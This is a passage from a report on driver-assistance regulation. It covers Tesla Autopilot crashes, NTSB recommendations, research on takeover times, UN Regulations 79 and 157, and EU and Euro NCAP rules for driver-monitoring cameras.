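The UN limits would have been much stricter. The driver's last input, an increase in the set speed, came 1 minute 51 seconds before impact. Under the UN sequence, he would have had to touch the wheel or lose the automatic steering before he reached the truck. He might have looked up if he touched the wheel, though he had answered seven warnings on that trip without becoming attentive.

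Tesla shortened some warning intervals that September. Above 45 mph on roads it considered suitable, the first warning now came after two minutes, or three minutes if there was a car ahead. A driver who received three warnings could not use automatic steering for an hour or until the next restart. Regulation 79 has no equivalent of this lockout, which at least penalises a driver who keeps touching the wheel only to stop the warnings.

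### Mountain View, March 2018

On 23 March 2018 a Tesla Model X was following another car along US-101 in Mountain View, California, with Autopilot on. The highway divides there, and a paved triangle widens between the lanes until it meets a concrete barrier. Some of the lane markings were worn. About six seconds before impact, Autopilot steered left into the triangle. Two seconds later it no longer detected a car ahead, so it accelerated towards the set speed of 75 mph. The car struck the crash cushion in front of the barrier at 71 mph, and the driver died in hospital.

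A game was active on the driver's phone, and NTSB concluded in its 2020 report that the game had most likely distracted him. NTSB also blamed the road's upkeep. Another car had wrecked the crash cushion 11 days earlier, and the driver would most likely have survived if the state had repaired it.

The torque sensor registered no torque in the last six seconds. The car gave no warning because its software allowed three minutes without hands on the wheel in those conditions. The UN limits would not have required a warning then either, since the first one isn't due until 15 seconds after the driver lets go. Under those limits, the car might have interrupted the driver earlier in the trip, when the sensor registered no torque for about a third of the time Autopilot was on.

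The NTSB investigated four Tesla crashes between 2016 and 2019 in which Autopilot was on, and in all of them the critical events developed in less than 10 seconds. A hands-off timer can interrupt a long stretch of inattention, like the one at Williston, but it is too slow to catch a lapse of a few seconds. At 90 mph, Tesla's later software gave its first warning after 10 seconds, sooner than the UN requires, but the car would travel a quarter of a mile in that time.

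### NTSB's recommendations

After the Williston crash, the NTSB called steering torque a "poor surrogate" for the driver's engagement, because driving is a visual task and a driver may touch the wheel without looking at the road. In September 2017 it asked six makers of Level 2 cars (Volkswagen, BMW, Nissan, Mercedes-Benz, Tesla and Volvo) to find a more effective way to sense the driver's engagement and to alert drivers who weren't engaged. It didn't prescribe a method, but it pointed to cameras that were reaching the market. Lexus already had an eye-tracking system, and Cadillac's Super Cruise for the 2018 model year used infrared light to track the driver's head.

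By 2020 Tesla was the only one of the six that had not officially responded, according to NTSB, although it had told investigators about its new warning times. After Mountain View, NTSB also asked NHTSA to work with SAE International on performance standards for driver monitoring in Level 2 cars. The standards were to minimise driver disengagement, prevent complacency and account for foreseeable misuse. Once they existed, NHTSA was to require all new passenger vehicles with Level 2 systems to meet them. The request stayed open until 2026.

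NTSB had just rejected the common test of attention, and SAE's published scale of automation didn't define effective monitoring. An immediate mandate would probably have locked in either torque sensing or an unproven camera test. NTSB tried to avoid that, without leaving the matter to carmakers, by asking for a standard before a mandate.

NHTSA preferred to act on defects as they emerged. It had closed its own investigation of the Williston crash without ordering a remedy, but noted that this was not a finding "that no safety-related defect exists". NTSB called the agency's general approach to automated vehicles misguided because it relied on waiting for problems to occur.

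### Whether the hands-on rule was premature

The UN rule was easy to check, since testers needed only a track and a stopwatch. Makers already had the sensor it needed, while very few cars had a camera on the driver. The rule also changed what makers did, at least in design. Tesla told NTSB that its European cars were designed to meet the UN's warning times, at a time when its American cars could go for minutes without a warning. The difference was mostly software, so it must have cost little.

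Holding the wheel may also shorten the driver's response time. Regulation 79 caps the force needed to override the automatic steering at 50 newtons, roughly the weight of a five-kilogram bag, so a driver who is already holding the wheel can correct the car at once. The Mountain View driver had apparently done this on two earlier mornings, in February and March 2018, when the NTSB found that Autopilot had steered left in what seemed to be the same place. Both times the car detected his hands on the wheel, and he steered back within two seconds. The game was also active on his phone at some point during the March commute. He was presumably watching the road both times, so the two incidents can't separate the effect of holding the wheel from that of watching the road. But they make it plausible that holding the wheel helps in itself, even if it is a weak proxy for attention.

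The three checks give a mixed result. When the working party debated the draft in September 2016, the evidence of harm was limited but real. Laboratory experiments had found complacency 23 years earlier, simulator studies had linked automatic steering to lower attention, and the Williston crash had happened four months before. Level 2 cars were still fairly uncommon, so it was an easy time to impose requirements on them.

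The UN rule's greatest weakness is the validity of its test. The track procedure was repeatable, but it established only that warnings came on time. Nobody had shown that drivers whose cars passed it paid more attention, and NTSB rejected the torque measure before the rule was due to take effect in early 2018. The rule also allowed 15 seconds before the first warning, which looks long compared with the intervals tested in research. A 2015 NHTSA study cited by NTSB found that drivers were more attentive when prompted after 2 seconds of disengagement than after 7.

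Treating hands on the wheel as the only evidence of attention therefore fits the definition of a premature mandate. The limit on hands-off time was easier to defend. It ruled out the long intervals that Tesla's American software allowed, and it was better than no limit while researchers looked for a good test of attention.

The UN could have kept that limit as a stopgap and let makers qualify instead by showing that their system kept drivers' eyes on the road. But even a car that watched the driver's face had to check for hands, and a hands-free system such as Super Cruise could not qualify under category B1. Makers thus had less reason to fit cameras in Europe, where the hand check was compulsory and sufficient. The UN wrote a separate regulation to move from checking hands to checking eyes, *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which entered into force in September 2024.

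## Takeover requests are studied and then standardized, 2013 to 2022

Regulation 79 required drivers to hold the wheel while the car steered. A Level 3 system allows the driver to let go and read, so hands and eyes no longer show whether the person is doing their job. The driver must instead be able to take back control when the car issues a takeover request, and to do so in time. Researchers studied how long this takes for years before the UN put a figure into law in 2020, but their results did not support any single number.

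### Five seconds or seven

*Take over!* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013) reported an experiment with 32 BMW employees in a moving simulator. The simulated car drove itself at 120 km/h while they did a visually demanding task on a screen. The experimenters had told them that the system was flawless and needed no watching. After about a quarter of an hour, the vehicle in front swerved to reveal a crash blocking the lane, and at the same moment a tone and an icon signaled the participant to take over. Half had 5 seconds before they would hit the wreck, and half had 7. Another 17 people drove the same route by hand, with no warning.

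| | 5-second budget | 7-second budget |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time to first deliberate braking | 2.06 s | 3.10 s |
| Mean time to first deliberate steering | 2.27 s | 3.65 s |
| Mean acceleration, after automated driving | 6.8 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² |
| Mean acceleration, driving by hand throughout | 2.9 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |

Acceleration here combines braking and swerving, so a lower figure means a smoother manoeuvre. Drivers with more time also waited longer before they first braked or steered, 2.9 seconds with the long budget compared with 2.1 with the short one. They used about 0.8 of the two extra seconds before acting and had the other 1.2 for the manoeuvre.

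Even with the extra time, their accelerations were about three times as high as those of people who had been driving all along, and only a few in either group looked over their shoulder before changing lanes. The lane beside them was empty in the simulation, but it might not have been on a real motorway. The groups were small (the analysis kept 28 of the 32), and the difference in acceleration between the two budgets was not statistically significant, though the differences from manual driving were. Seven seconds nevertheless became a common budget in later experiments, according to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles.

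### Requests without an emergency

Many takeovers on a real motorway would be more routine than this, such as when an exit is coming up. In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) had 26 people take over when nothing was wrong, after either reading a newspaper or watching the system drive. Response times were longer and more varied after reading. Eureka's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety* gives the range as 1.9 to 25.7 seconds at a simulated 70 mph, so the car travelled about half a mile during the slowest response. The participants were hardly taken by surprise, since the requests came every 30 to 45 seconds.

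A driver who takes 25 seconds when nothing is at stake might take only five if there were a wreck ahead. The long times therefore partly reflect willingness, and a regulator can't use them to determine how fast people are able to react. They do show how long drivers take to respond to a routine request. Stanton told The Engineer, in *UK team flags importance of transition time for driverless cars*, that designers must accommodate the full range of response times, and the researchers warned against using experiments on emergencies to set the lead time for routine requests. Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues point out in *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet* that the distribution has a long tail of slow responses, so a lead time based on the average driver is too short for a large part of the driving population.

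*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest statistical synthesis, covering 520 average takeover times from 129 studies. It compared conditions within the same study, then across studies, and then combined both in one model. All three methods led to the same conclusions. People took over sooner when the situation was urgent, when they had already been through a takeover in the experiment, and when the request came with a sound or vibration. They took longer when they were holding a device or doing a visual task. Age had no consistent effect.

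The mean of those 520 averages is 2.72 seconds, and they range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest comes from an experiment in which drivers saw a 60-second countdown and used about a third of it. When the mean was higher, times usually varied more between drivers, so the slowest drivers fall furthest behind in conditions where the average is already slow. Martens and Zhang (2020) caution in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that their meta-analysis used means, although collisions happen to the outliers, and that it measured how quickly people took over, not how well.

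Nearly all of this work used simulators. Liang and colleagues calculate an average time of only 1.14 seconds for 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers recorded in real cars. That average probably doesn't show how quickly ordinary owners would take over, because people testing a prototype tend to be trained and already watching the road.

Experimenters who recommended a time budget for takeovers chose anything from 5 to 15 seconds. Speed alone doesn't explain the differences, since one group settled on 5 seconds at 72 km/h and another on 15 seconds at 60 km/h. Some wanted to prevent crashes, others wanted drivers to feel comfortable, and they tested different hazards. *When Context Dominates*, a 2026 simulator study by Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, found that whether drivers met a pedestrian or a crashed car affected their takeovers more than the task they had been doing.

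Liang and colleagues conclude that no fixed time budget can suit every driver and situation. They propose that the car predict how long its driver will need and add a buffer. In the experiments that allowed the calculation, the recommended budget averaged 2.65 seconds of takeover time plus 6 seconds of buffer. They also expect results to worsen again when the budget is much too long, partly because drivers may dismiss an early request as a false alarm, but this idea is preliminary and nobody has measured it properly. Predictions of an individual's takeover time on the road are not yet reliable enough to support a legal requirement.

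### Touching the wheel and understanding the road

Most of these studies stop the clock when the driver first brakes or steers. Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath, in *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, a 2017 study for German insurers, kept it running. Sixty people aged 20 to 76 drove a simulator in one of four ways: by hand, watching the automation, reading on a tablet, or playing Tetris, which the researchers chose because it is hard to put down. After the most distracting drives, 90 percent of drivers had reached each of these steps within the times shown:

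| Step after the takeover request | Time by which 90 percent had done it |
|---|---|
| First look at the road | 3–4 s |
| Hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals | 6–7 s |
| Automation switched off | 7–8 s |
| First look at a mirror and at the speedometer | 12–15 s |

The movements come early because they are practised and need little thought. A driver can grasp the wheel without knowing how fast the car is going or whether a lorry is alongside. Finding out takes several looks in different directions, and the driver must also predict what other vehicles will do. Distracted drivers reached these later steps up to 5 seconds after manual drivers, and even those told to watch the automation were slower than manual drivers.

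A glance at the speed display is only a proxy for understanding, since a driver may read the traffic correctly without checking the speedometer, or may look at it and take nothing in. Even so, the gap of about five seconds between switching off the automation and checking the surroundings means that many of these drivers were in charge of a car before they knew what was around it.

### What Regulation 157 requires

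The UN adopted Regulation 157 in June 2020, and it took effect on 22 January 2021. It covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive the car in its lane on roads without pedestrians or cyclists and with a barrier between opposing traffic. The amended text, the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), requires the car to handle the whole driving task while the system is on, including failures and emergencies.

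The car has to recognise every situation in which it needs the driver back. If it knows of the event in advance, such as a motorway exit, it must issue the transition demand early enough to come to a standstill before the event even if nobody responds. If the event is unforeseen, such as roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings, it must issue the demand on detecting it. The same applies when a fault stops the system meeting the regulation. The demand then follows this sequence, with distances that assume the car holds its speed for the first ten seconds and then brakes steadily at 4 m/s², the most the regulation normally allows:

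| Time after the demand begins | What the car does | Distance at 60 km/h | Distance at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | Shows a picture of hands and a wheel, with a sound or vibration, and blanks any film or game on its own screens | 0 m | 0 m |
| 4 seconds at the latest | Makes the warning stronger and includes a vibration or similar physical signal | 67 m | 144 m |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Starts the minimal risk manoeuvre, with hazard lights and a more urgent warning | 167 m | 361 m |
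| About 14 seconds (60 km/h) or 19 seconds (130 km/h) | Comes to a standstill | 201 m | 524 m |

The car keeps driving throughout the first ten seconds. It is allowed to slow down but normally not to stop. In a severe failure, it can skip the wait and begin the manoeuvre immediately. It should stop where the risk is lowest. That may be the hard shoulder if the car can change lanes by itself, and otherwise it is the car's own lane. The car then stays there until the driver moves it, and the driver has to restart it before switching the system back on.

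A driver can end the demand with the system's own off switch, or by steering, braking or accelerating with a hand on the wheel. Taking hold of the wheel also works, but only if the car confirms that the driver is attentive by detecting at least one of three signs: eyes mainly on the road ahead, eyes on the mirrors, or head turned towards the driving task. This is a clear improvement on Regulation 79, which required only a hand on the wheel. But in the insurers' study, nearly all drivers had looked at the road within 4 seconds, long before they had checked their mirrors, so many drivers would pass the attention check while still knowing little about the traffic around them.

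The rule on screens has a similar gap. It covers the car's own displays, but the car can't switch off a phone, and handheld devices were among the things that slowed drivers' takeovers in the meta-analysis.

### What the ten seconds protect against

A driver who uses the full ten seconds may take over too late to avoid a stationary lorry. A system approved for 60 km/h need only detect things 46 metres ahead, which the car covers in 2.8 seconds. At 130 km/h the minimum is 150 metres, which it covers in 4.2 seconds.

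The UN therefore based the detection ranges on the distance the car needs to stop. Braking at 5 m/s², it can stop from 60 km/h in 28 metres and from 130 km/h in 130 metres, so the ranges leave a margin of about 20 metres at either speed. The regulation requires the car to stop before a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane, and to brake as hard as necessary if a collision is imminent, without relying on the person in the driver's seat.

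The ten-second minimum wait protects against unnecessary stops on a motorway. If cars braked to a halt after three seconds, many would stop in traffic just as their drivers were about to take the wheel, and might be hit from behind. Ten seconds gives most drivers time to take over first. The car must also keep driving safely for those ten seconds after requesting a takeover. At 130 km/h it covers 361 metres in that time, more than twice the distance its sensors must cover when it makes the request. A car that loses the lane markings may have to slow down well before the ten seconds are up.

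Ten seconds fits the evidence fairly well for this purpose. It is far above the average takeover time and longer than 90 percent of the insurers' distracted drivers needed to switch off the automation. A 2017 review of 17 studies had already judged it adequate. The distracted drivers needed 12 to 15 seconds to check their surroundings, but a driver can also take over while the car is braking, which extends the real limit to about 14 seconds at 60 km/h and 19 at 130. The slowest of Eriksson and Stanton's volunteers would have exceeded both limits. A Level 3 car would then have stopped with its hazard lights on, which is sometimes dangerous but much better than a collision at full speed.

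### Checking that somebody is there

A takeover request is useless if the driver is asleep or in the back seat. Under Regulation 157, the car must issue a transition demand if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the belt. It must also keep checking for signs that the driver is available, such as blinking, open eyes, deliberate head or body movements, or use of the controls. If it detects fewer than two different signs in 30 seconds, it warns the driver, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it issues a transition demand.

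Suppose a driver passes out just after giving the last of these signs. The car may take 30 seconds to detect this, warn for 15 and wait another 10, so it may not start to brake for 55 seconds. It then stops after travelling roughly a kilometre in total at 60 km/h, or just over two at 130 km/h. Makers may also design the car to react sooner, for instance when a camera detects closed eyes. Regulation 79 also allows about a minute without a response, but after that the car only stops steering, whereas a Level 3 car drives competently throughout and then stops.

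These checks test whether drivers are available, which is a lower standard than attention. Someone absorbed in a film still blinks and shifts in the seat, so they count as available, which is right for a system that permits films. The hand on the wheel was a proxy for attention, so it was harder to satisfy honestly than these checks are.

Every car with the system must also carry a recorder. It logs when and how the system went on or off, each transition demand and the reason for it, every minimal risk manoeuvre and emergency manoeuvre, detected collisions, and severe failures. Each entry gives the time to within a second and the software version. The data must survive a crash and resist tampering. Investigators can thus establish whether the person or the car was driving without having to rely on witnesses. The required entries don't show where the driver was looking or how much they had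 understood, so a driver who was confused could still be recorded as having taken over promptly.

### From 60 to 130 km/h

The original regulation allowed use only in passenger cars and only at speeds up to 60 km/h, which in practice limited use to traffic jams. Germany proposed raising the limit to 130 km/h in September 2020, four months before the regulation took effect, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2020). Japan, Canada and the United States did not support the proposal. The UN adopted the higher limit in June 2022, and it has applied since 4 January 2023.

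The UN kept the ten seconds but required that, above 60 km/h, the car be able to change lanes during a minimal risk manoeuvre. Stopping in lane is the danger that grows most with speed, because drivers on a fast motorway don't expect a stationary car as they would in a jam. The UN thus improved what happens when the driver fails to respond, and didn't try to work out how much longer a driver needs at 130 km/h. That was probably the better use of the evidence, since the research had found no reliable relation between speed and the time people need.

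When the UN voted on the higher limit, the first car approved under the regulation had been on sale for about a month, so there was almost no experience on the road to support the change.

### Who is responsible while the car drives

Approving a car leaves open what its driver may do. Germany addressed this early, in a 2017 amendment to its Road Traffic Act. The driver may turn away from the traffic while the system drives, but must stay alert enough to take back control without delay. The driver must do so when the system issues a takeover request, or when the driver notices, or should notice from obvious circumstances, that the system can no longer work as intended, for example after a tyre bursts.

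German law treats the person as the driver even while they are reading. After a crash, the vehicle's keeper is liable regardless of fault, and compulsory insurance covers that liability. The driver can avoid personal liability by showing that they were not at fault. The recorder is very important for this because its data can show that the car had not issued a takeover request. The law does not define "without delay" in seconds, so a court would have to decide whether a driver who took nine seconds was careless. The second duty is also awkward because it requires someone who is allowed to look away to notice things.

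Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 separates the driver's responsibility from the company's more clearly. The person in the driving seat, called the "user-in-charge", has immunity from prosecution for how the car drives itself. A company, the authorised self-driving entity, answers to the regulator for the driving. The user must still be fit and licensed to drive, and remains responsible for matters such as insurance. Under a separate Act of 2018, the insurer compensates the victim first and may then recover the money from whoever was at fault. The 2018 Act applies to cars on the government list of self-driving vehicles described in the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*.

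The 2024 Act requires a transition period long enough for the person to prepare to take control, and it requires the car to deal safely with the situation if they don't, but it sets no number of seconds. The person's immunity generally ends with that period, so the period is a legal boundary as well as a technical one. A driver who is slow to respond could in principle become answerable for the car before taking control, which is a strong reason to set the period by slow drivers rather than average ones. The government has planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, so no court has yet tested the boundary.

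### Few cars, and then fewer

Audi presented a Level 3 traffic-jam system with its A8 in 2017 but never activated it for customers, and abandoned it in 2020. Honda put the first such system on the road in March 2021, when it began leasing 100 Legend saloons in Japan. Mercedes-Benz received the first approval under Regulation 157 in December 2021 and started selling Drive Pilot in Germany in May 2022, as an option costing at least 5,000 euros on two of its most expensive models. BMW followed with the 7 Series in 2024.

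Honda's figure of 100 cars is the only firm one. Mercedes and BMW do not appear to have published how many customers bought the option, but they offered it on so few models and in so few places that the total must be tiny beside the millions of Level 2 cars in use. Mercedes raised its system's top speed to 95 km/h in 2025, but by early 2026 no company sold private buyers a system that could drive at the full 130 km/h allowed.

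Carmakers then began to withdraw from Level 3. Stellantis reportedly shelved a Level 3 system in 2025 because of its cost and doubts about demand. In January 2026 Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of the revised S-Class for similar reasons and concentrated on a more capable Level 2 system, and BMW reportedly planned the same for the revised 7 Series. Drive Pilot compared poorly for buyers because it needed expensive extra sensors and worked only on motorways in suitable weather, at first only in slow traffic, while a Level 2 system cost less and worked in many more places. Level 2 also leaves responsibility with the driver, which is the incentive for makers that Koopman described.

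### Did the rule come before the market?

The UN adopted Regulation 157 nine months before Honda first leased a car with the kind of system it covers, and almost two years before Mercedes sold one. But the drafters were writing for products that companies had already designed. Audi had shown its system in 2017, and the documents listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 157* show that trade bodies for carmakers and parts suppliers were submitting their own definitions and draft text by January 2019.

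The order also follows from type approval. Regulation 79 ruled out continuous hands-off steering, so makers in UN countries could hardly sell a Level 3 car until a regulation described one. The United States is a rough comparison because it had no federal standard for takeover requests to prevent sales, and Level 3 did no better there. Mercedes obtained permission from Nevada and California only in 2023, and no other maker joined it in selling such cars to the public. The 60 km/h limit must have made the European product less attractive, but cost and narrow usefulness probably contributed more to its failure than the rule did.

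On the three checks, the UN had very little evidence when it acted. No Level 3 cars were on sale, so none had crashed. The evidence on takeover times came almost entirely from simulators, and nobody had shown that cars which passed the approval tests produced safer takeovers in traffic. The ten-second requirement could therefore count as premature. However, a mistake would do limited harm, because the rule forced no one to install anything and doesn't rely on the driver to prevent a crash. If ten seconds turns out to be too short, the main result will be more cars stopping on motorways, and the UN can amend the number.

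Finding out whether the takeover time the UN chose is too short requires data on takeovers by ordinary owners in real traffic. The cars' recorders would capture the timing, but so few cars have been sold that they have recorded little. The evidence is still mostly the simulator work that existed when the UN made its choice. Work on a wider UN regulation for automated driving and on a Chinese standard for Level 3 went ahead without much more evidence.

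## Europe requires cameras that watch the driver, 2019 to 2026

UN Regulation 157 requires a Level 3 car to check that the driver is available to take over, but very few people own one. Since July 2026, the European Union has applied a related idea to every new car, which must warn a driver who looks down for too long even if the car has no automation. In practice, this means a camera pointed at the driver's face.

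### Dates first, tests later

Regulation (EU) 2019/2144, from November 2019, lists safety systems that new cars, vans, buses and lorries must have. Two of them monitor the driver, one to warn of drowsiness and the other to warn of distraction. The regulation defined each system in general terms and set deadlines, but left the technical requirements and tests to the European Commission, the EU's executive body.

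The drowsiness rules took effect in July 2022. The distraction rules followed on 7 July 2024 for new models and on 7 July 2026 for all new vehicles, according to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2590* (2023). This gave makers two more years to adapt models already on sale.

The distraction test came late in this schedule. A preparatory study for the Commission, *Technical support to assess the upgrades necessary* by Laxton, Oliveira and colleagues (2022), dates from December of that year, and the Commission adopted the test in July 2023. The European Parliament took two extra months to examine it and let it pass in November (Parltrack, *Detailed rules concerning the specific test procedures and technical requirements*, 2023), less than eight months before the first deadline.

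The dates were already set in law, so the Commission's main choice was how strict to make the requirements. In both acts it called the existing technology relatively immature and said the requirements should therefore be "realistic and attainable". It planned to adopt stricter distraction rules by July 2027 that would cover, for example, repeated short glances and drivers whose minds wander while their eyes stay on the road.

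### Drowsiness, judged from the driving

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021) does not require a camera for the drowsiness system. The system monitors the driving for signs of drowsiness, such as fewer small steering corrections and more large, sudden ones, or wandering within the lane. It switches on above 70 km/h because these signs are hard to detect in town traffic.

The car must warn a driver who reaches level 8 on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, on which people rate themselves from 1 (extremely alert) to 9 (fighting sleep). A driver at level 8 is sleepy and has to make some effort to stay awake. A track test can't reproduce this state, so the maker has to test the system on at least ten people, who normally rate their own sleepiness about every five minutes during the test. The main measure is sensitivity, the share of drowsy episodes in which the system gave a warning.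 Average sensitivity has to be above 40 percent in a simulator or 35 percent on an open road. A maker can also pass with a lower sensitivity, 20 percent in a simulator, if the system reaches it for nearly all drivers.

Suppose each of ten people becomes drowsy once in the simulator. A system that warns five of them passes and one that warns four fails, though four would be enough in a road test. The Commission tells makers to minimise errors, but the pass criteria don't limit false alarms, so a system that often warned alert drivers could still pass.

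Palao, Fredriksson and Lenné say in *Euro NCAP's Current and Future In-Cabin Monitoring Systems Assessment* that steering and lane position are not a reliable way to detect drowsy drivers. Palao works for Euro NCAP and Lenné for Seeing Machines, which supplies driver-monitoring cameras and so has a commercial interest in the question. But a pass mark of 40 percent suggests that the Commission didn't expect much from the method either.

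### Where a driver may look, and for how long

The distraction rule depends on the direction of the driver's gaze. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023) divide the driver's surroundings into three areas, with angles measured from a standard eye position:

- Area 1 is the roof and anything more than 55 degrees to the left or right.
- Area 2 is the windscreen and windows, with a margin of 10 degrees around them.
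- Area 3 is whatever remains more than 30 degrees below the horizontal, such as the driver's lap, the gear lever and most of the centre console.

Only a gaze into Area 3 counts towards a warning, unless the maker chooses to include more. The time allowed depends on speed:

| Speed | Time until the car must warn | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 6 s | 33 m |
| 49 km/h | 6 s | 82 m |
| 50 km/h | 3.5 s | 49 m |
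| 130 km/h | 3.5 s | 126 m |

The car may take another 1.5 seconds in conditions that the maker has declared difficult for the system. The warning combines a visual signal with a sound or vibration.

Both limits are well above the 2-second mark from the 100-Car study, so a driver is already in the dangerous range before the car has to react. The car need not respond at all if the driver stares out of a side window or reads a phone held up in front of the windscreen. A touchscreen high on the dashboard may fall within the 10-degree margin around the windscreen, and then the car need not respond to a driver looking at it either.

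The rule also does not cover repeated short glances. Suppose a driver typing a message at 100 km/h looks down for 2.5 seconds and then up for 1 second, ten times in a row. The driver has looked at the phone for 25 of 35 seconds, and the car has travelled nearly a kilometre, but no single look reached 3.5 seconds. The manufacturer decides how long an upward glance must last to reset the timer, and the required minimum is only 50 milliseconds, to allow for the eye's natural jumps.

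### One success in three attempts

In an approval test, at least one driver looks at a fixed point in each of up to 14 zones, including both knees, the lap, the passenger's footwell, the air vents, the instrument cluster and the infotainment screen. The driver does this once at 20 to 35 km/h and once at 50 to 65 km/h. Before each look, the system must have classified the driver as attentive for at least 15 seconds. The car must then warn the driver within the time in the table, plus half a second for measurement error.

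If no warning comes, the testers may try that point twice more, with the driver acting out a different kind of distraction each time. One warning in three attempts is enough, but a car that misses all three at any point fails the whole test. The Commission allows the repeats because human behaviour is always somewhat uncertain, so a miss may be the test driver's fault. The repeats also make the test easier to pass. A system that missed one look in five at random would pass all 28 measurements about 80 percent of the time.

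By default the test driver wears no glasses, hat or mask and has no beard, though the manufacturer may allow them. Many real drivers would be harder to track, so the manufacturer must also submit evidence from repeated trials that the system works for a representative part of the EU's drivers, within its declared limits. As with the drowsiness rule, the track test counts only missed warnings, not false ones.

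The act requires the car to monitor the driver's gaze by day and night, and a camera is the only practical way to do that. But the act is written as a performance rule and doesn't explicitly require a camera, because the Commission wanted it to be neutral about technology.

### Privacy and the off switch

The title of Carscoops' *Every New Car In Europe Now Spies On Your Face* (2026) shows how some people saw the requirement when it reached all new cars. The Commission had anticipated this objection. The distraction system may use images of the driver but must not identify the person. It may continuously record and keep only the data it needs to work, and only within a closed loop. EU data-protection law applies to anything else. The drowsiness act has similar limits.

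n-tv's *In Neuwagen sind nun Kameras Pflicht* (2026) reported that even data-protection advocates were content with these limits. But the track test doesn't examine what the system stores, so the approval body has to rely on what the maker tells it. The ban on identifying people also covers only the distraction system, so if a maker used the same camera for another purpose, such as recognising the owner, only general data-protection law would apply.

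Carmakers may let drivers turn off only the distraction warnings or the whole distraction system, and may offer both options. Drivers can turn off drowsiness warnings but not the monitoring itself. Anything a driver has turned off comes back on when the driver next starts the car. The car may also suspend distraction warnings automatically while a Level 2 or Level 3 system with suitable monitoring of its own is running.

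This is a more careful compromise than the American interlock of 1974, whose many opponents could not legally avoid it without changing the law. A driver who finds the European system unbearable can turn it off in a few seconds, but has to do so again on every trip. A driver who wants to stop it permanently could tape over the camera. The car must then show a constant failure light, which an inspector can check at the periodic test, but it doesn't have to do anything more.

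### Euro NCAP asks for more

Euro NCAP began to assess cameras that monitor the driver in January 2023, 18 months before the law required distraction warnings in any new model. It worked out the criteria with experts from carmakers and suppliers. In the 2026 ratings, driver monitoring is worth 25 points, up from 2, according to Auto Express, although the whole scoring system changed at the same time. The current criteria are in Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026):

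| | EU law | Euro NCAP, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | 3.5 s from 50 km/h, 6 s from 20 km/h | 3 to 4 s from 20 km/h |
| Repeated short looks | No requirement | 10 s in total within 30 s, or another method |
| Where the driver looks | Area 3 | Also side windows, mirrors, the passenger's face and the back seat |
| Phone | Only in Area 3 | Also on the dashboard or held up near the wheel or windscreen |
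| Test driver | No glasses, hat, mask or beard by default | Wears a cap, hat, mask or dark glasses, chosen at random |
| Switching off | Allowed until the next start | Allowed until the next journey, but not with one quick push |

The driver who typed a message in 2.5-second glances would get an alert under these criteria. The fourth glance brings the total to 10 seconds, 13 seconds after the driver first looked down. The 1-second glances at the road don't reset the count. According to Palao and colleagues, only a look at the road of at least 2 seconds reset it under the 2023 criteria. Under the 2026 criteria, the driver must instead look up for long enough to take in the situation fully, and each maker declares its own reset time.

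Detecting phone use earns separate points. In the harder half of the phone test, testers place the phone where a driver looking at it seems to look ahead, such as at the top of the steering wheel. This is the trick that Koopman described, and a system that tracks only the head can't detect it. Engineers call a shift in gaze an "owl" movement when the head turns and a "lizard" movement when mainly the eyes move. Typical phone use involves lizard movements, so the camera has to track much smaller movements to detect it.

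EU law and Euro NCAP differ most in what the car does after it detects a distracted driver. The law requires only a warning. Euro NCAP gives about half of the points for distraction warnings and the rest for changes to the car's other safety systems. When the driver is looking at a mirror or the instruments, all of the points are for those changes. If the driver has looked away for a second, the collision warning or automatic brake must be ready to act at least 0.2 seconds earlier than usual, which is about 4 metres of travel at 80 km/h. The driver hears nothing from this change unless there is danger ahead. Euro NCAP gives two more points to cars that can slow down and stop safely when the driver no longer responds.

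Because the car can compensate in this way, Euro NCAP lets carmakers suppress distraction warnings for the rest of a journey once the driver has acknowledged the first one, provided the safety systems stay on alert. This is probably better than the law's off switch, which removes the warning and puts nothing in its place, but unlike the law, it is optional for carmakers.

### How often the car complains

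A threshold that catches more distraction also produces more nuisance alerts. Seeing Machines' *European NCAP Driver State Monitoring Protocols* (2026) summarises a 2023 study by Mulhall and colleagues that counted how often people in everyday driving met Euro NCAP's definitions of distraction. Drivers looked away for at least 3 seconds once every 1.1 hours, and reached the limit for repeated glances once every 4.8 hours. Someone who drives an hour a day would get an alert for a long look on most days, even from a system that made no errors.

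A poor system would be much worse. Mirrors and instruments are close to screens and other distractions, and some systems can't tell which of them a driver is looking at. Seeing Machines estimates that counting glances at mirrors as distraction would almost triple the number of alerts. The company sells more precise systems, so it has an interest in this estimate, but its reasoning is plausible. Even correct alerts mostly come when nothing is about to go wrong, so drivers rarely see evidence that they were right.

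Euro NCAP has struggled to turn this concern into a criterion. The March 2025 version of its *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* required a minimum level of user acceptance for any points. The July 2026 version no longer lists that condition. Under the *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026), a tester instead drives each car on public roads and notes irrelevant alerts, such as a distraction warning while looking straight ahead. Euro NCAP may withhold points if the problem is serious, but it doesn't specify how many false alarms would count as serious. The road test still goes beyond what the law requires. ETSC supports similar checks for speed-limit warnings, arguing that such systems are only as effective as their information is reliable.

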